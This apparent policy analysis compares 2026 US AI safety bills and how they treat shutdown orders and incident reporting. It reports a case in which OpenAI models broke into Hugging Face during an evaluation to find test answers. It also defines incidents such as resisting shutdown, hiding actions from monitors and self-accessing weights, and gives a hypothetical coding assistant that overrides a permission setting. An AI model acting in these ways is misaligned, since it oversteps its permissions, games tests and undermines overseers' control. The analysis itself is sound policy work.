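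Like SB 53's heavier duties, the act would not cover a well-funded new company with no revenue. It is also narrower than SB 53 in counting only revenue from the AI technology itself. A very large company that gives its model away, or profits from it indirectly through advertising, could argue that the act does not cover it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The secretary would also have to decide which year's cloud prices to use for the $100 million test. If the secretary used current prices, the threshold would rise as computing gets cheaper, as SB 1047's would have.

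Covered companies would have to be able to suspend individual users, stop a model from producing answers, and shut it down completely. SB 1047 had a similar shutdown duty, but an official who wanted to force a shutdown would have had to go to court. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could order one after any of four kinds of covered incident:

- **Resisting shutdown.** The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
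- **Serious harm.** The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

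Only the second kind requires harm, and the others could include a lot of ordinary misbehaviour. Suppose a permission setting stops a coding assistant from finishing a task, so the assistant changes the setting without asking. Read literally, the act counts that as a loss of control, and the company would have 15 days to report it. A popular assistant might do this many times a day. The act excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but it does not exempt minor incidents from reporting.

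An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a covered incident has occurred, and orders a response in proportion to it.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and activity records, tells users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department verifies this, by inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and reports to Congress.
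4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Most violations carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions carry up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company earning $500 million a year from its models would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

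These powers are strong, but the bill's practical provisions are less developed. The secretary would have 90 days to write the mandatory rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply before they saw the guidance. The secretary would also have to consider how companies make model weights available, but the bill does not define what a shutdown would mean for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

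### Why the breach was probably exempt

Under the act, an event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. On the most natural reading of the act, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach, and the secretary could not have ordered a shutdown because of it.

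The department's lawyers would have one good reply, which is that the act defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a model inside another company's computers is no longer in one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the act does not define. The models had broken in to look for answers to the test they were taking, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the test was still going on.

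Even without the exemption, the breach would not fit every category. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which probably caused far less than $100 million in damage. The loss-of-control category fits better, though OpenAI might have replied that a high score was the goal it had set and that only the method was unintended.

The sponsors described the bill differently. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as addressing the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and a second case, in which the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The second case does not fit the bill's text either. The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident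 has occurred, and having a dangerous ability is not an incident. The old export law, one of the powers Bullock and colleagues surveyed in 2024, let the government shut down models because of their abilities, which the new bill would not have allowed.

A testing exemption is reasonable in itself, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory and a duty to report every instance would discourage them from trying. The drafters could have solved the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Lieu and Moran had two days after OpenAI's disclosure to revise the bill before introducing it, but the text Lieu's office posted is still stamped 13 July. Having a finished draft let them respond quickly, but they seem to have introduced it without checking it against the incident they cited.

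### The FRONTIER Act and the laws already in force

The FRONTIER Act's definition fits the breach better. Its list of critical safety incidents, as summarised by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes loss of control and does not require anyone to be hurt. The exception for designed evaluations applies only to a different item on the list, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. In a statement from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, described the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

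The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the private organisations that audit developers. The largest developers would publish safety frameworks and publicly justify any material change to them. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model in an emergency.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it. Officials may need to lower it as better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous.

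California's SB 53 was already in force in July, but it probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt. The one reporting category that does not require an injury covers models that deceive their developer. It excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and a hacking test is arguably not one of those, but officials would still have had to show both that the model deceived its developer and that catastrophic risk was materially higher. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force.

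Whether the EU's AI Act applies is less clear. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test, to which the European Commission could answer that the conditions became real when the models entered another company's systems. The exemption also would not cover tests of a model already on the market. The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle some of these questions, although the breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

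OpenAI proposed a rule that fits the breach more closely than any of these. Lehane wrote in September that companies should have to notify the victim promptly if a model gets around another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems "during development or evaluation". The proposal is much narrower than a shutdown power, but it covers laboratory tests, which is when the breach happened.

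### Congress leaves without a vote

Sponsors of the existing bills pushed for action over the summer. In an interview on 6 August, Lieu said the Kill Switch Act had to pass that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 1 September, Trahan asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act and called existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

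Attention rose again in the second week of September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten human existence. On 9 September Lehane announced that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. But Lehane did not name a federal bill, saying only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

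Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on S. 2938, citing recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms". On 16 September a coalition asked the Senate to make government-set standards and independent audits mandatory and to preserve strong state laws. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), cites the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, and two sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode.

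House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were not persuaded. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House left for recess without voting on it.

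Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring a shutdown capability. Advocates like to cite such figures, and voters can easily support an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks. Still, few AI proposals start with that much support among voters of both parties.

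September was closer to a salience spike than to the policy window OpenAI called it, because it lacked the political support that a window requires in Kingdon's model. The problem had attention and the solutions were written, but the Speaker would not schedule a vote and the president might not have signed a bill. Solender noted that the two parties now work together most often in response to crises, and cited bills from the Congress that followed the COVID-19 outbreak and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Those bills had support from the president and the leaders of both chambers, which the AI bills lacked.

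### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

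In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

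The main difference from Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act, which makes the company obey first and appeal afterwards, is that Anthropic's proposal makes the government win the dispute before the company has to obey. The model would presumably stay in use until then.

Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, after the export order and its dispute with the Department of War. But a judge who must decide technical questions from scratch may be slow to act in an emergency, and the draft did not make up for this with strong supervision in normal times. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

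Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. His most convincing criticism was that the draft would have displaced state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE without letting the Commerce Department set safety standards, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. A weak law passed while attention was high could therefore have stayed in force long after the attention was gone.

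Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much more demanding law that would place evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

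### New texts after the elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Axios had suggested in June that if they won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main federal bill.

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and give officials emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections. In a statement published with *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. Beyer said the sponsors were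 still asking experts and safety leaders for comments on the legal text.

A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

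The same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Sam Altman had recommended this kind of licensing to the Senate in 2023. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer displaced stronger state laws. The change probably made the bill more acceptable to Democrats, but Obernolte, a longtime supporter of preemption, had not formally joined the new version. Trahan said the two were still talking.

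| Bill | Who could stop a model | Condition | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No general preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Secretary | Emergency | Displaces those on frontier AI |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | Displaces those on frontier AI |
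| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval for release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Allowed |

Sponsors wrote the two most demanding bills after the incidents, in less than five months, but they had earlier work to build on. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that runs an evaluation system and can block dangerous models. Much of that structure was already in Obernolte and Trahan's July bill. The June draft may have been most useful as a text for later drafters to copy and strengthen.

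The most prominent bills came from congressional offices. Outside groups commented on drafts and endorsed bills, and Trahan credited critics of the June draft with improving the FRONTIER Act, but how much of the wording these groups supplied is not public. The best-known text from outside Congress was Anthropic's, which the company had promised to revise within days.

The executive branch was moving faster than Congress, as it had in 2023. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as putting the Trump administration's existing approach into law. They report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

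The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in early 2027, those provisions would take effect in the second half of 2028. Its sponsors will have to introduce it in the new Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.
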